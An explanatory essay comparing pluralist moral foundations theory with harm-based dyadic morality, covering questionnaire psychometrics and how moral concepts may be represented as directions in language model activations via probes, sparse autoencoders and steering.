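# One Moral Concept or Many: Harm-Based and Pluralist Theories of Moral Judgment as Guides to Language Model Representations

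## Theories of moral judgment and directions in a language model

Moral psychology is the study of how people come to judge that an act is wrong. Moral psychologists have long disagreed about how many basic ingredients these judgments have. Moral monists think there is one, often harm, while moral pluralists think there are several that do not reduce to one another. Recently the same disagreement has arisen about large language models, the programs behind chatbots, which learn from human writing and can make moral judgments.

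In *Affect, Culture, and Morality, or Is It Wrong to Eat Your Dog?*, Haidt, Koller and Dias (1993) used a story that shows where harm-based and pluralist theories disagree. A woman cleaning out her closet finds an old national flag she no longer wants, so she cuts it up and cleans her bathroom with the rags. The researchers told this story to adults and children in Brazil and the United States, and asked whether the act hurt anyone and whether somebody should stop or punish the woman.

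If a listener calls the act wrong, a pluralist can accept that the listener objects to the woman betraying a symbol of her country or defiling something sacred. For many people, disloyalty or defilement is reason enough to condemn an act, even without a victim. A harm-based monist looks for a victim. A minority of the adults in the study named one, mostly the country, though some named the flag itself. Schein and Gray (2018), in *The Theory of Dyadic Morality*, would expect such answers. They argue that people condemn an act to the degree that they see someone intentionally damaging a vulnerable victim, and a patriot may well see the nation as vulnerable.

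Graham, Haidt and colleagues (2013), in *Moral Foundations Theory*, frame the dispute as a question of how many "irreducible basic elements" are needed to explain the whole moral domain. They propose at least five (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity), with liberty as a possible sixth. Monists propose only one, which for the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg was justice and for harm-based theorists is harm. Jared Piazza and Paulo Sousa, in an essay for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP), illustrate the harm-based view with everyday cases before rejecting it: hitting is wrong because it hurts, infidelity because it pains a partner, and tax evasion because other taxpayers suffer for it. Schein and Gray accept that people hold many different values but deny that a separate mechanism underlies each kind. Their monism therefore concerns the process of judging, not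 the variety of things people condemn.

Both theories describe how people judge, rather than what is right. Graham and colleagues call their project "descriptive, not normative". A utilitarian, who thinks that only well-being matters in the end, can consistently believe that most people also react to disloyalty and impurity. Haidt is a pluralist about judgment but favors a form of utilitarianism for laws and public policy. People with different moral views can also accept harm-based monism. In an earlier SPSP essay, *Making Sense of Moral Disagreement*, Schein and Gray mention a Southern Baptist preacher who wrote to thank them for recognizing that his congregation opposed gay marriage because they saw it as harmful.

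In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) ask whether a language model trained on human discourse represents the moral concerns separately or along a single axis. Understanding what "axis" means here requires looking at what a model computes.

### Activations and directions

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. It processes the text through a stack of layers, each of which performs a round of arithmetic. After each layer, the model has a long list of numbers for every token, called an activation. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) examines OLMo-2 1B, a small open model with 16 layers and 2,048 numbers in each activation. The model's weights, which set the arithmetic, stay fixed after training, while the activations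 are computed anew for each text. Since a sentence has many tokens, a researcher who wants one activation per sentence must choose how to get it. Yu and colleagues use the last token's activation, while Reblitz-Richardson averages the activations of all the tokens.

None of the 2,048 numbers is labeled "loyalty". Researchers usually assume that a concept corresponds to a direction, which is called the linear representation hypothesis. The 2,048 numbers can be treated as the coordinates of a point in a 2,048-dimensional space. If texts about betrayal tend to lie further along some line in that space than other texts do, that line is a direction for betrayal. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a weak form of the hypothesis, that some features are approximately linear, from a strong form, that all or nearly all are. Work on moral directions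 needs only the weak form, provided that moral concepts are among the approximately linear features.

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) uses "linear" for three claims: a simple classifier can read the concept from the activation, adding the concept's direction to the activation can change the output, and the activation as a whole is a sum of such directions. Researchers use probes for the first, steering for the second and sparse autoencoders for the third.

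The simplest way to find a direction is to subtract averages. Take a set $A$ of texts that show the concept and a contrast set $B$ of texts that do not, and compute

$$v = \text{mean activation of } A - \text{mean activation of } B.$$

Suppose, to keep the arithmetic small, that an activation had only two numbers. Neutral sentences average (1, 1), sentences about disloyal acts (4, 5), and sentences about cruel acts (5, 4). Subtracting the neutral average gives a disloyalty direction of (3, 4) and a cruelty direction of (4, 3). Cosine similarity measures how far the two agree:

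$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|} = \frac{3 \times 4 + 4 \times 3}{5 \times 5} = 0.96.$$

A cosine of 1 means that two directions are identical, and 0 means that they are at right angles. Disloyalty and cruelty, at 0.96, are about 16 degrees apart, so here they are almost the same direction. A third direction of (4, −3), which might stand for the past tense, has a cosine of 0 with disloyalty, since 12 − 12 = 0.

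In a space of 2,048 dimensions, two directions picked at random are almost always close to perpendicular, with a cosine within a few hundredths of zero. A cosine of 0.25 between two directions in a real model is therefore far more agreement than chance would produce, even though two arrows at that angle on paper would look nearly perpendicular.

The choice of contrast set can also change the answer completely. If we compare the disloyal sentences with the cruel ones instead of the neutral ones, the disloyalty direction becomes (−1, 1). The reverse comparison gives (1, −1) for cruelty, so the cosine is now −1. The activations are unchanged, but the subtraction has removed whatever the two kinds of wrongdoing had in common. Testing whether moral concepts share a component therefore requires a contrast set that doesn't remove it. Yu and colleagues use several contrasts, comparing each foundation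 sometimes with the other foundations and sometimes with breaches of social convention.

Training a linear probe is another way to find a direction. The probe is a small classifier that multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds up the products, and sorts the text by whether the total passes a threshold. Training adjusts the weights until the probe sorts its example texts well, and the final weights are the coordinates of a direction. Reblitz-Richardson trains one probe per foundation, each on pairs of a sentence with moral content and a neutral sentence of similar length, structure and topic, and compares the directions. Reblitz-Richardson calls the pattern "collapse" if the cosines between the directions are all near 1, "isolation" if they are all near 0, and "integration" if the directions are distinct but still related.

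A successful probe shows that information can be read from a model's representations, but not that the model uses it. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) reviews two checks. Because a probe can score well by memorizing particular words, researchers also train it on random labels and measure how much better it does on the real ones. Elazar and colleagues removed the direction that a probe had found and measured how the model's performance changed.

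### Sparse autoencoders and steering

A language model has to represent far more features than an activation has numbers. According to the superposition hypothesis, summarized in *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026), it does this by letting the features' directions overlap. This makes it harder to compute a clean direction from examples. If most of the sentences about disloyalty involve soldiers, the "disloyalty" direction may partly represent soldiers. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) describes this kind of contamination for steering in general.

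Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to pull the overlapping pieces apart. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild a model's activations $h$ from a large dictionary of fixed directions $d_i$:

$$h \approx f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + \dots + b.$$

Each $d_i$ is the direction of one feature, $f_i$ is how strongly that feature is active on the text, and $b$ is a constant. The dictionary has more entries than the activation has numbers, but training keeps nearly all the $f_i$ at zero for any given text, which tends to make each feature stand for one narrow thing.

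The autoencoder learns its features without labels, so researchers have to name them afterwards. Yu and colleagues first pick the features whose directions have the highest cosine similarity with a foundation's direction. They then search 50,000 web documents for the passages that activate each feature most, have the language model GPT-5.1 draft a description of what those passages share, and check the descriptions by hand. Calling a feature "betrayal" therefore means that its strongest examples looked like betrayal to a reader. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* also cites growing evidence that sparse autoencoders often do worse than simple linear methods.

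Steering tests whether a direction does anything. While the model runs, the researcher adds a multiple of the direction to the activation,

$$h' = h + \alpha v,$$

and watches whether the answers change. A positive $\alpha$ pushes towards the concept and a negative one away from it. The weights stay as they were, so the effect ends when the adding stops.

Cosine similarity determines how much steering along one direction also moves the activation along another. In the toy example, the disloyalty direction scaled to length 1 is (0.6, 0.8), and the cruelty direction is (0.8, 0.6). Steering with $\alpha = 5$ along disloyalty moves the activation by (3, 4). This also moves it along cruelty by 3 × 0.8 + 4 × 0.6 = 4.8, which is 5 times the cosine of 0.96. It does not move the activation along the past-tense direction, which is perpendicular to disloyalty. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis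 for Language Model Steering* (2026) explains that the projection onto a direction reflects the strength of the concept and that, in the ideal case, perpendicular concepts do not interfere with one another. However, this guarantee assumes a special measure of angle (the "causal inner product"), which need not match the ordinary cosine, and perfect right angles are rare in practice. Later layers also transform the altered activation, so only an experiment can show how steering affects the model's answers.

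### Base and instruction-tuned models

A base model has been trained only to predict the next token across a huge body of text. An instruction-tuned model is a base model that its developer has trained further to follow requests and behave as an assistant. The chatbots people use are instruction-tuned models.

The base model is arguably better suited to the psychologists' dispute, since whatever moral concepts it has come from its training text. Further training adds the developer's decisions about tone, caution and what to refuse. But someone who wants to change the values of a model in use has to work with the tuned version, and tuning may have altered a direction found in the base model. Reblitz-Richardson studies only base models, while Yu and colleagues compare seven base models with their tuned versions.

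### One edit or several

A developer whose model defers too readily to people in authority might want to weaken that tendency without making the model less kind.

If a single feature lay behind all of the model's moral judgments, a developer could make the change in one place. Arditi and colleagues (2024), whose work Reblitz-Richardson discusses, found a roughly similar case outside morality when they traced the refusals of instruction-tuned models to a single direction. But weakening a single moral feature would weaken every judgment that depends on it, including objections to cruelty. To weaken deference alone, the developer would have to leave that feature in place and change what activates it, so that the model no longer treated disobedience as harmful.

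If the model had several moral features, the developer could in principle weaken authority and leave care unchanged. But the developer would have to find and test each feature separately, and edits to different features could work against each other. For example, one of Reblitz-Richardson's test cases is a nurse who gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following protocol would mean hours more of agony. Strengthening both care and respect for authority would push the model's verdict on the nurse in opposite directions. If the features overlapped, editing one would also change the others.

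A model could also have both a general feature and several specific ones. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) reports that some directions track truthfulness across many domains and others only within one, and that the narrow ones steer the model more effectively. If moral concepts were represented the same way, a developer who found the general direction first might reasonably assume it was the only one and use it to edit the model, although the narrow directions would work better.

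## Moral foundations theory: several distinct moral concerns

Moral foundations theory began as an objection to how narrowly psychologists had defined morality. Kohlberg believed morality was based on justice alone, and he regarded respect for authority and loyalty to one's group as a stage that children ought to outgrow. He thought that with enough practice at taking other people's perspectives, they would come to accept authority and loyalty only where these served justice. In 1982 Carol Gilligan argued that the ethic of care did not derive from justice, and Kohlberg eventually agreed. But both still took morality to be about how individuals should treat one another, as Graham and colleagues point out in their history of the field.

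The anthropologist Richard Shweder found people in India who moralized much more than that. Among Brahmins, it is immoral for a son to eat meat or cut his hair in the ten days after his father's death, because doing so breaks purity rules connected with "death pollution". Atari, Haidt and colleagues note in *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (2023) that people in Western countries don't consider these acts disrespectful to the father. (WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic.) Shweder proposed that people around the world talk about morality in terms of three ethics: autonomy, which concerns harm, rights and justice; community, which concerns duty, respect and loyalty; and divinity, which concerns purity, sanctity and sin.

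Haidt had worked with both Shweder and Alan Fiske, who sorted social relationships into four types, but could not merge their two schemes. So in 2004 Haidt and Craig Joseph reviewed both schemes and three other works, including a list of human universals and Frans de Waal's account of the building blocks of morality in other primates. They looked for concerns that appear in moral codes all over the world and that evolutionary theorists could already explain. They compared these concerns to taste receptors. Cuisines differ enormously, but they all have to please a tongue with the same five kinds of receptor. Haidt and Joseph's five best candidates were care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity.

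By 2013 Graham and colleagues had based the theory on four claims, and said they would abandon it if psychologists disproved any of them. The first is that the mind has a "first draft" of morality before any experience, and the second is that culture then revises this draft. The third is that most moral judgments are quick intuitions, which people defend with reasons afterwards. The fourth is that our ancestors evolved several sets of intuitions because they faced several recurring social problems.

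An experiment with rhesus monkeys illustrates what Graham and colleagues mean by a first draft. Young monkeys with no fear of snakes watched a video of an adult monkey reacting with fear to a plastic snake, and after one viewing they feared it too. A video of a monkey reacting the same way to plastic flowers did not make them fear the flowers. Graham and colleagues think children are similarly ready to learn some moral lessons and not others, so it is easier to teach a child revenge than love of enemies.

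The claim that the foundations are innate is therefore weaker than it may sound. Haidt, Graham and Peter Ditto, replying to Schein and Gray on the SPSP blog, complain that their critics treat each foundation as an isolated mechanism that detects only one kind of wrong. They mean only that evolution has prepared people to moralize certain concerns as they grow up. They also grant that people judge acts harmful more often than disloyal or impure, certainly in Western cultures. These qualifications make the theory more plausible but harder to test, because if one act can strike the same person as both harmful and degrading, an overlap between two concerns is no longer evidence against the theory.

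### The foundations and the problems behind them

For each foundation, Graham and colleagues distinguish the original triggers, which the intuition evolved to detect, from the current triggers, which set it off today. The original trigger for care was one's own child in distress. Human children are helpless for an unusually long time, and mothers who responded quickly to signs of suffering raised more of them. People now also feel protective towards baby seals, because their proportions are similar to those of human babies.

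| Foundation | Evolutionary problem | Original triggers | Current triggers | Typical emotions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | Protecting children | A child's suffering or need | Baby seals, cute cartoon characters | Compassion, anger at the perpetrator |
| Fairness | Gaining from two-way partnerships | Cheating, cooperation, deception | Marital infidelity, a vending machine that keeps the money | Anger, gratitude, guilt |
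| Loyalty | Forming cohesive coalitions | A threat or challenge to the group | Sports teams, nations | Group pride, rage at traitors |
| Authority | Getting on with those above and below in a hierarchy | Signs of high and low rank | Bosses, respected professionals | Respect, fear |
| Sanctity | Avoiding infectious disease | Waste products, diseased people | Immigration, unconventional sex | Disgust |

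Liberty, the possible sixth foundation, is a concern about oppression.

Critics called the original list arbitrary, since Haidt and Joseph had taken it from five books and articles. In reply, Graham and colleagues set out five criteria for a foundation:

1. People commonly condemn violations that do not affect them, for example in gossip about cheats.
2. They react quickly and emotionally, and with a particular kind of feeling ("cruel!" or "unfair!") rather than general disapproval.
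3. The concern is widespread across cultures, though some may suppress it. Hunter-gatherer societies count for more, because they may live more as our ancestors did.
4. There is evidence that the concern is innate, either from other primates or from children too young to have learned it.
5. An established evolutionary theory explains how the concern gave its bearers an advantage.

Care meets all five criteria. Infants, for example, prefer puppets that help others to puppets that hurt them. Fairness also does well, although the evidence from other primates is mostly anecdotal and researchers dispute the few laboratory results. Authority has clear precursors in primate hierarchies, but in 2013 nobody had shown it in infants. There was no evidence of sanctity in either primates or infants. Graham and colleagues could offer only the game of "cooties", in which children pass on an imaginary contamination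 by touch. It appears at about seven or eight, far too late to rule out learning. Sanctity was therefore the weakest of the five foundations by these criteria, and much of the dispute with harm-based theorists is about sanctity.

The criteria are good tests of whether a concern is moral and whether it is innate, but they hardly test whether it is separate from the others. A taboo could be ancient, universal and quick to provoke disgust, and people might still condemn those who break it because they see the violation as harmful.

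Physiological studies test more directly whether these concerns are separate. When Cannon and colleagues recorded tiny facial movements, sanctity violations produced the most disgust and harmful acts the most anger, but unfairness produced the second most disgust. Parkinson and colleagues scanned people's brains as they read stories about physical harm, dishonesty and sexual deviance. Each kind of story engaged different regions, and the researchers concluded that no single system is involved in all moral judgments and only in them. That may be right, but the regions that responded to physical harm were ones people use to understand and imagine actions, so some of the differences could come from the stories' content rather than from how people judged them.

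### Individualizing and binding foundations

Graham and colleagues call care and fairness, which protect individuals, the individualizing foundations. The binding foundations are loyalty, authority and sanctity, which hold groups and institutions together. This division follows Shweder's ethics, with the individualizing foundations corresponding to autonomy and the binding foundations to community and divinity.

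Haidt and Graham predicted in 2007 that liberals would rely more on the individualizing foundations and conservatives more on the binding ones. Studies using several methods have found this pattern. Conservatives agreed more than liberals with statements about loyalty, authority and sanctity, and wanted more money to violate these principles. Researchers also counted words related to each foundation in sermons and found the same difference between liberal and conservative churches.

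Graham and colleagues also report how each foundation correlates with political conservatism in twelve parts of the world. Among 80,322 Americans, the correlations were −0.35 for care, −0.44 for fairness, 0.47 for loyalty, 0.56 for authority and 0.58 for sanctity. The averages across all twelve areas were −0.20, −0.32, 0.37, 0.48 and 0.49. Liberals and conservatives both value care and fairness highly, and they differ more over the binding foundations of loyalty, authority and sanctity.

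This is good evidence that people's moral concerns vary along more than one dimension, but not that there are five distinct concerns. Political differences separate the concerns into two groups and reveal little about differences within each group. A finding by van Leeuwen and colleagues (2012), cited in the lecture notes *Moral Pluralism*, has the same limitation. People from regions with historically higher levels of infectious disease endorsed the binding foundations more strongly, but not care or fairness. If sanctity alone had evolved to protect against disease, we might have expected it to stand out, but loyalty and authority followed the same pattern.

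A study of attitudes to 27 social groups provides better evidence. The researchers matched each group to a foundation, for instance police officers to authority and virgins to sanctity. People's scores for the matching foundation best predicted how they felt about a group, even after allowing for political ideology.

### The Moral Foundations Questionnaire

Most of these findings depend on the Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ), which Graham, Haidt and colleagues published in 2011. It has 30 items, six for each of the five foundations. In the first half, people rate how relevant certain considerations, such as whether some people were treated differently from others, are to deciding whether something is wrong. In the second half, they rate their agreement with moral statements. One purity statement is that people should not do disgusting things even if nobody is harmed.

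If there are five foundations, questionnaire answers should fall into five groups. Someone who agrees strongly with one loyalty item should tend to agree with the other loyalty items more than with items about authority or care. Factor analysis can test this. The researcher specifies which items belong together and calculates how well that grouping reproduces the correlations in the data. One common measure of fit is the comparative fit index (CFI), for which 1 is perfect, 0.95 is good and 0.90 is usually acceptable. Another is the root-mean-square error of approximation (RMSEA), for which lower is better and a value under 0.08 is usually acceptable.

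In 2011 five factors fitted the answers better than two factors (individualizing and binding) or one. Researchers in several other countries found the same ranking. But Atari and colleagues, who include some of the theory's founders, acknowledge that in all these studies the five-factor model fell well short of the conventional thresholds for good fit. Zakharin and Bates, in *Remapping the foundations of morality* (2021), tested earlier researchers' models on 2,271 people and found that none fitted adequately. They then built a model that did fit and replicated it, with 11,496 people across five studies.

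The questionnaire had other faults. The care and fairness items had somewhat low internal consistency, with reliabilities of 0.66 and 0.64 in one American and Indian sample, where 0.70 is the usual minimum. In Iran the five-factor structure did not hold, and translators struggled with an item about acts being "unnatural". A British study found two factors, compassion and traditionalism. Iurino and Saucier compared 27 countries using a 20-item version and concluded that the scores did not mean the same thing across countries. Doğruyol and colleagues found the short version stable across WEIRD and non-WEIRD societies, but Atari and colleagues object that dividing the world's cultures into two groups hides most of the variation.

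### What the 2023 revision repaired

Atari and colleagues rewrote the questionnaire from scratch. They started with 116 items and cut them to 50 using samples from the United States, India, Iran, Ecuador and China (3,360 people in all). They then gave the 50 items to 3,902 people in 19 other countries, about 205 in each. Based on the answers, they dropped another 14 items and tested the remaining 36 on the same data. People now rate how well each statement describes them on a scale from 1 to 5.

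The revision's biggest change in content was to split fairness into equality and proportionality. Equality is the wish for equal treatment and equal outcomes, and one item is that the world would be better if everyone made the same amount of money. Proportionality is the wish for rewards to match contributions, so that harder workers end up with more. Across the 19 countries, the average correlation between the two was only 0.21, ranging from −0.04 in Belgium to 0.47 in the United Arab Emirates. People on the left endorsed equality more, and people on the right endorsed proportionality more. The split is probably the revision's clearest success, since the old scale's single fairness score had hidden a difference that people often argue about.

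Reliability also improved. Atari and colleagues report averages from 0.82 for purity to 0.90 for care, using a somewhat different measure of reliability. In another study of 1,410 people, mostly Americans, the new questionnaire explained on average 37% of the variation in 30 related measures, such as religiosity and support for redistribution, compared with 30% for the old one.

The fit is harder to assess because it depends on how strict the test is. With the 19 countries pooled and every item free to relate to every factor, six factors fitted very well (CFI 0.979, RMSEA 0.024). When each item could relate only to its own foundation, the CFI fell to 0.896, although the RMSEA of 0.052 was still good. The results are less encouraging in the paper's supplement, where Atari and colleagues test the countries one by one. The CFI ranged from 0.79 in Argentina to 0.91 in the United Arab Emirates,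 and it reached 0.90 only there and in New Zealand. After the researchers allowed for 21 extra correlations between items of the same foundation, the average was 0.89. So the new questionnaire's structure holds up reasonably well across countries, but its fit is still a problem.

Purity remains the hardest foundation to measure. People with the same underlying level of concern should give similar answers wherever they live, but for purity 39.5% of the relevant parameters differed between countries, above the usual limit of 25%. The other five foundations were within the limit, though loyalty only just (24.6%). The purity item about treating the body as a temple was related more strongly to the authority factor (0.37) than to the purity factor (0.21).

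### How far the foundations separate

All 1,410 people in the study answered both questionnaires, so the study also shows how the foundations relate to one another. Each row of this table shows how one new score correlates with the five old ones.

| New score | Old care | Old fairness | Old loyalty | Old authority | Old purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.57 | 0.45 | −0.02 | −0.01 | 0.02 |
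| Equality | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Proportionality | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Loyalty | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| Authority | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| Purity | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.76 |

Care is almost unrelated to the binding foundations of loyalty, authority and purity. But the new loyalty score correlates almost as strongly with the old authority score (0.67) as with the old loyalty score (0.70). The binding foundations are not quite interchangeable, because when Atari and colleagues used all five old scores together to predict each new binding score, the old score for the same foundation was the strongest predictor. Still, for these mostly American respondents, the evidence for two broad groups is much stronger than the evidence for three separate binding concerns.

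Even the two groups are hard to find outside the United States. Atari and colleagues drew a network for each country, linking foundations whose scores were related after controlling for the rest, and looked for clusters. Among 262,629 American visitors to the researchers' website, the old questionnaire had separated individualizing from binding foundations cleanly. The new one produced a similar split in a sample of 515 Americans, with care and equality in one cluster and everything else, including proportionality, in the other. Sixteen of the 19 other countries had only one cluster. Ireland and New Zealand resembled the United States, while in Peru equality clustered with purity. The researchers conclude that the grouping depends on culture. Proportionality may not fit neatly into either group even in the West, since *Moral foundations theory and its implications for the World Values Survey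 community* describes it as a bridge between liberal and conservative moralities.

A monist might take the single cluster as a sign that one concern underlies all the others. A pluralist could answer that this conclusion is premature, because all 36 items are worded in the same direction, so people who tend to choose high numbers will score high on everything.

Factor analysis and network analysis show only which concerns vary together from person to person, not how any one person arrives at a judgment. Two separate processes might vary together because the same upbringing strengthens both, and a single process might produce several factors if people differ in which acts they apply it to.

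### The Moral Foundations Vignettes

Scott Clifford and colleagues published the Moral Foundations Vignettes in 2015 to measure how strongly people condemn particular acts, such as a disloyal one, rather than whether they agree that a value like loyalty matters. Each vignette describes someone violating one foundation in a single sentence, and people rate how wrong the act is. *The Effect of Ideological Identification on the Endorsement of Moral Values* explains that the vignettes control for sentence structure and complexity and avoid references to particular social groups, so that differences in ratings should come from the kind of violation. This also makes them convenient for work on language models, because a researcher can feed a model each sentence and compare the activations.

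The vignettes include liberty and divide care into emotional and physical harm. *Moral foundations of pro-choice and pro-life women*, which used 21 of them, gives an example of each:

- **Emotional care:** a woman comments out loud on how fat another woman looks in her jeans.
- **Physical care:** a zoo trainer jabs a dolphin to make it entertain customers.
- **Fairness:** a boy skips to the front of a line because his friend works there.
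- **Liberty:** a man forbids his wife to wear clothes he has not approved.
- **Loyalty:** the US ambassador jokes in Great Britain about the stupidity of Americans.
- **Authority:** an employee tries to undermine all of the boss's ideas in front of others.
- **Purity:** a morgue employee eats pizza off a dead body.

Readers can easily find a victim in most of these scenarios. The boss may feel humiliated, the wife is certainly worse off, and the dead person's family would be horrified. The researchers labeled each scenario with the foundation they had in mind, but a reader who condemns the employee may be thinking mainly of the boss's feelings.

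### Morality as cooperation

Pluralists have never agreed on a list of moral concerns. In 2007 the theory's founders offered $1,000 to anyone who could establish a new foundation or show that they should merge or drop existing ones. Nobody won the full prize, but three entries won $500 each for proposing liberty, efficiency and ownership. Ravi Iyer, one of the founders' collaborators, has questioned whether separating loyalty and authority is useful.

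Oliver Scott Curry and colleagues have a rival list of seven moral concerns: family, group, reciprocity, bravery, respect, fairness and property. Curry's theory, morality as cooperation, starts from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. In many such situations people do better by cooperating, and Curry regards moral rules as solutions to the different problems that cooperation poses. Helping relatives gives rise to duties to family, coordinating for mutual benefit gives rise to loyalty to the group, and trading favors over time requires reciprocity. The other four are ways to settle a conflict without a damaging fight. The stronger party can show bravery, the weaker can show respect, or the two can divide what they want fairly or leave it with whoever had it first.

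Purity is missing from Curry's list because avoiding disease is not in itself a problem of cooperation. Atari and colleagues object to the omission. In their data, people endorsed all six foundations more strongly the further their culture was from that of the United States, but the correlation was by far the highest for purity (0.43, against 0.25 for loyalty, the next highest). The two sides disagree because they build their lists differently. Haidt and Joseph began with what people around the world moralize and then looked for evolutionary explanations, whereas Curry begins with problems of cooperation and asks what morality they should produce. The lists also classify some of the same concerns differently. Obedience to parents counts towards authority on the revised questionnaire, but it could belong to family or to respect on Curry's list.

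## Dyadic morality: perceived harm behind every moral judgment

Pluralists keep revising their lists of moral concerns. Schein and Gray compare the categories on these lists to genres of music, because critics can sort songs into rock and jazz without supposing that listeners have a separate mechanism for hearing each. Their theory, dyadic morality, holds that people treat a concern as moral because they see harm when someone violates it.

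The theory grew out of research on how people perceive minds. *The ABC of moral development* describes a large survey in which Gray asked people about the mental capacities and moral standing of adults, babies, animals and God, among others. Gray found that people judge minds on two dimensions: agency, the capacity to plan and act, and experience, the capacity to feel. They think puppies and children have mostly experience, God and Google have mostly agency, and adults have both. They hold beings with agency responsible for their actions and want to protect beings with experience.

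In 2012 Gray, Liane Young and Adam Waytz combined the two dimensions and proposed that people recognize a wrong by its "intentional moral agent" and "suffering moral patient". Schein and Gray later conceded that the theory's early claims had gone beyond the evidence. By 2018 they were describing the patient as vulnerable rather than suffering, which makes it easier to count damage to a soul or a society as harm.

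### The ingredients of a moral judgment

*The Theory of Dyadic Morality* defines harm as an intentional agent causing damage to a vulnerable patient. A car accident can hurt someone badly without being harm in this sense, because nobody intended it. Each part of the definition is a matter of degree and depends on what the person judging perceives. Schein, Goranson and Gray (2015) write in *The uncensored truth about morality* that people are angriest when the powerful hurt the powerless, such as when a CEO kicks a baby, and least angry when a baby bites a CEO.

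Harm is one of three ingredients in a moral judgment, along with a norm violation and negative feelings. Giving a stranger a million dollars is unusual but upsets nobody. If a man in a restaurant spits in his own soup before eating it, he breaks a norm and disgusts the other diners, yet few of them would call him immoral. Schein and Gray's explanation is that he harms no one.

They liken the three ingredients to the heat, oxygen and fuel that a fire needs, but admit that theirs are less distinct. Harming someone usually breaks a norm and upsets people, so an experimenter who adds harm to a story often adds the other two as well.

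### Comparison, completion and the loop between them

Suppose a father smokes in his car while his small daughter sits in the back. How does an onlooker decide whether this is wrong?

Schein and Gray think the onlooker judges the father's smoking much as people decide whether an animal is a bird. People compare the animal with a typical bird, so they recognize a robin faster than an ostrich. For moral judgments, the typical case is an agent damaging a patient. The father's smoking matches this fairly well, because he lit the cigarette on purpose, the girl is young and cannot get out, and the smoke is bad for her lungs. Hitting her would be a closer match, since he would then mean to hurt her, and smoking alone on a hillside would be a much weaker one. Schein and Gray call this process dyadic comparison. It is quick and needs no deliberate reasoning.

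Neil Hester, Keith Payne and Gray tested this with a made-up verb. They asked people to judge, under time pressure, sentences about John "gishing" Mary and variations on them. People condemned John more if he gished someone than if he simply gished, more if he did it intentionally than by accident, and more if Mary cried than if she laughed. Nobody has learned a rule against gishing, so the condemnation must have come from the structure of the sentence. This is good evidence that perceived harm is enough to make an act seem wrong, although it can't show that harm is always necessary.

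There is similar evidence for real behaviors like smoking. Pratt, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Health Behaviors Are Moralized When Perceived to Cause Harm*, note that people long saw smoking as a personal choice and condemned it morally only after learning that secondhand smoke harmed children. In two experiments that varied how much a health behavior harmed other people, participants moralized it more when the harm was greater. One of the experiments also tested disgust, which had no effect of its own.

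Dyadic completion works in the opposite direction. An onlooker who already thinks smoking is immoral may see victims even on the hillside: the man's future self, the children who might copy him, or the taxpayers who will pay for his treatment. People can also fill in other missing parts of the template. After a natural disaster, they look for an agent to blame, such as a company or God. They also hold a driver more responsible for a crash if he was rushing home to hide cocaine than if he had an innocent reason to hurry. Filling in a missing victim matters most to the dispute with pluralists, because it would explain why people report victims in stories that psychologists wrote to be harmless.

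Joshua Rottman and colleagues found signs of both processes in seven-year-olds. They described invented behaviors to the children, such as people covering their heads with sticks. When they said that a behavior was harmful, the children judged it immoral, and still did so three months later. When they said only that it was "just wrong", the children came to associate it with harm. The second result supports completion, but it also shows that a child can acquire a moral belief from an adult before seeing any harm. Schein and Gray accept this, but predict that such beliefs will stay intuitive only to the extent that people come to connect them with harm.

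Comparison and completion can reinforce each other. An act that seems slightly harmful comes to seem slightly wrong, which makes it seem more harmful, and so on. Schein and Gray call this the dyadic loop and use it to explain how a private habit becomes a moral issue and how small disagreements grow. Someone who at first sees a little harm in cigarettes may come to see a great deal, while the loop never starts for a neighbor who sees none. People are already divided in this way over genetically modified food, which opponents see as harming children and the environment and supporters see as feeding the hungry.

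The loop should also make it easier for people to moralize an act than to stop moralizing it, because when evidence rules out one harm, they perceive another through completion. Schein and Gray's main historical example is masturbation, which they say became a moral outrage only after an anonymous pamphlet of the early 1700s described its dangers. However, the pamphlet's title refers to the "Heinous Sin of Self Pollution, and all its Frightful Consequences", so its author appealed to both purity and harm.

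If the loop exists, some of the theory's best-known evidence is weaker, because a correlation between perceived harm and condemnation shows little about which came first.

### One template for liberals and conservatives

In *The Unifying Moral Dyad* (2015), Schein and Gray argued that liberals and conservatives use the same template for moral judgment and differ only in where they see harm. Six of the predictions they tested illustrate their argument.

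If harm is central to people's idea of immorality, it should come to mind first. Schein and Gray asked 100 online participants to write down the first morally wrong act they thought of. Over 90% of the answers involved a perpetrator and a victim, among both liberals and conservatives. The answers included murder, abuse, theft and adultery. A pluralist could classify some of these under moral concerns other than harm. Graham and colleagues, for example, list marital infidelity under fairness.

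If dyadic morality is right, harmful acts should also seem the most immoral. When participants rated acts that were harmful, unfair, disloyal, disrespectful or gross, they did judge the harmful ones most immoral. But this result depends heavily on which acts the researchers pick. Schein and Gray make the same objection to studies that compare murder with bizarre but mild violations of purity.

The third prediction was about speed. Participants judged as quickly as they could whether each of 60 acts was immoral, harmful or unpleasant. They took about 600 milliseconds to call murder and rape harmful, 700 for adultery, 800 for lying and 850 for gossip. The more harmful an act was, the faster people also called it immoral, even after the researchers controlled for unpleasantness. People answered the question about harm at least as fast as the one about immorality, which is hard to reconcile with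 the idea that they invent the harm afterwards to justify their moral judgments.

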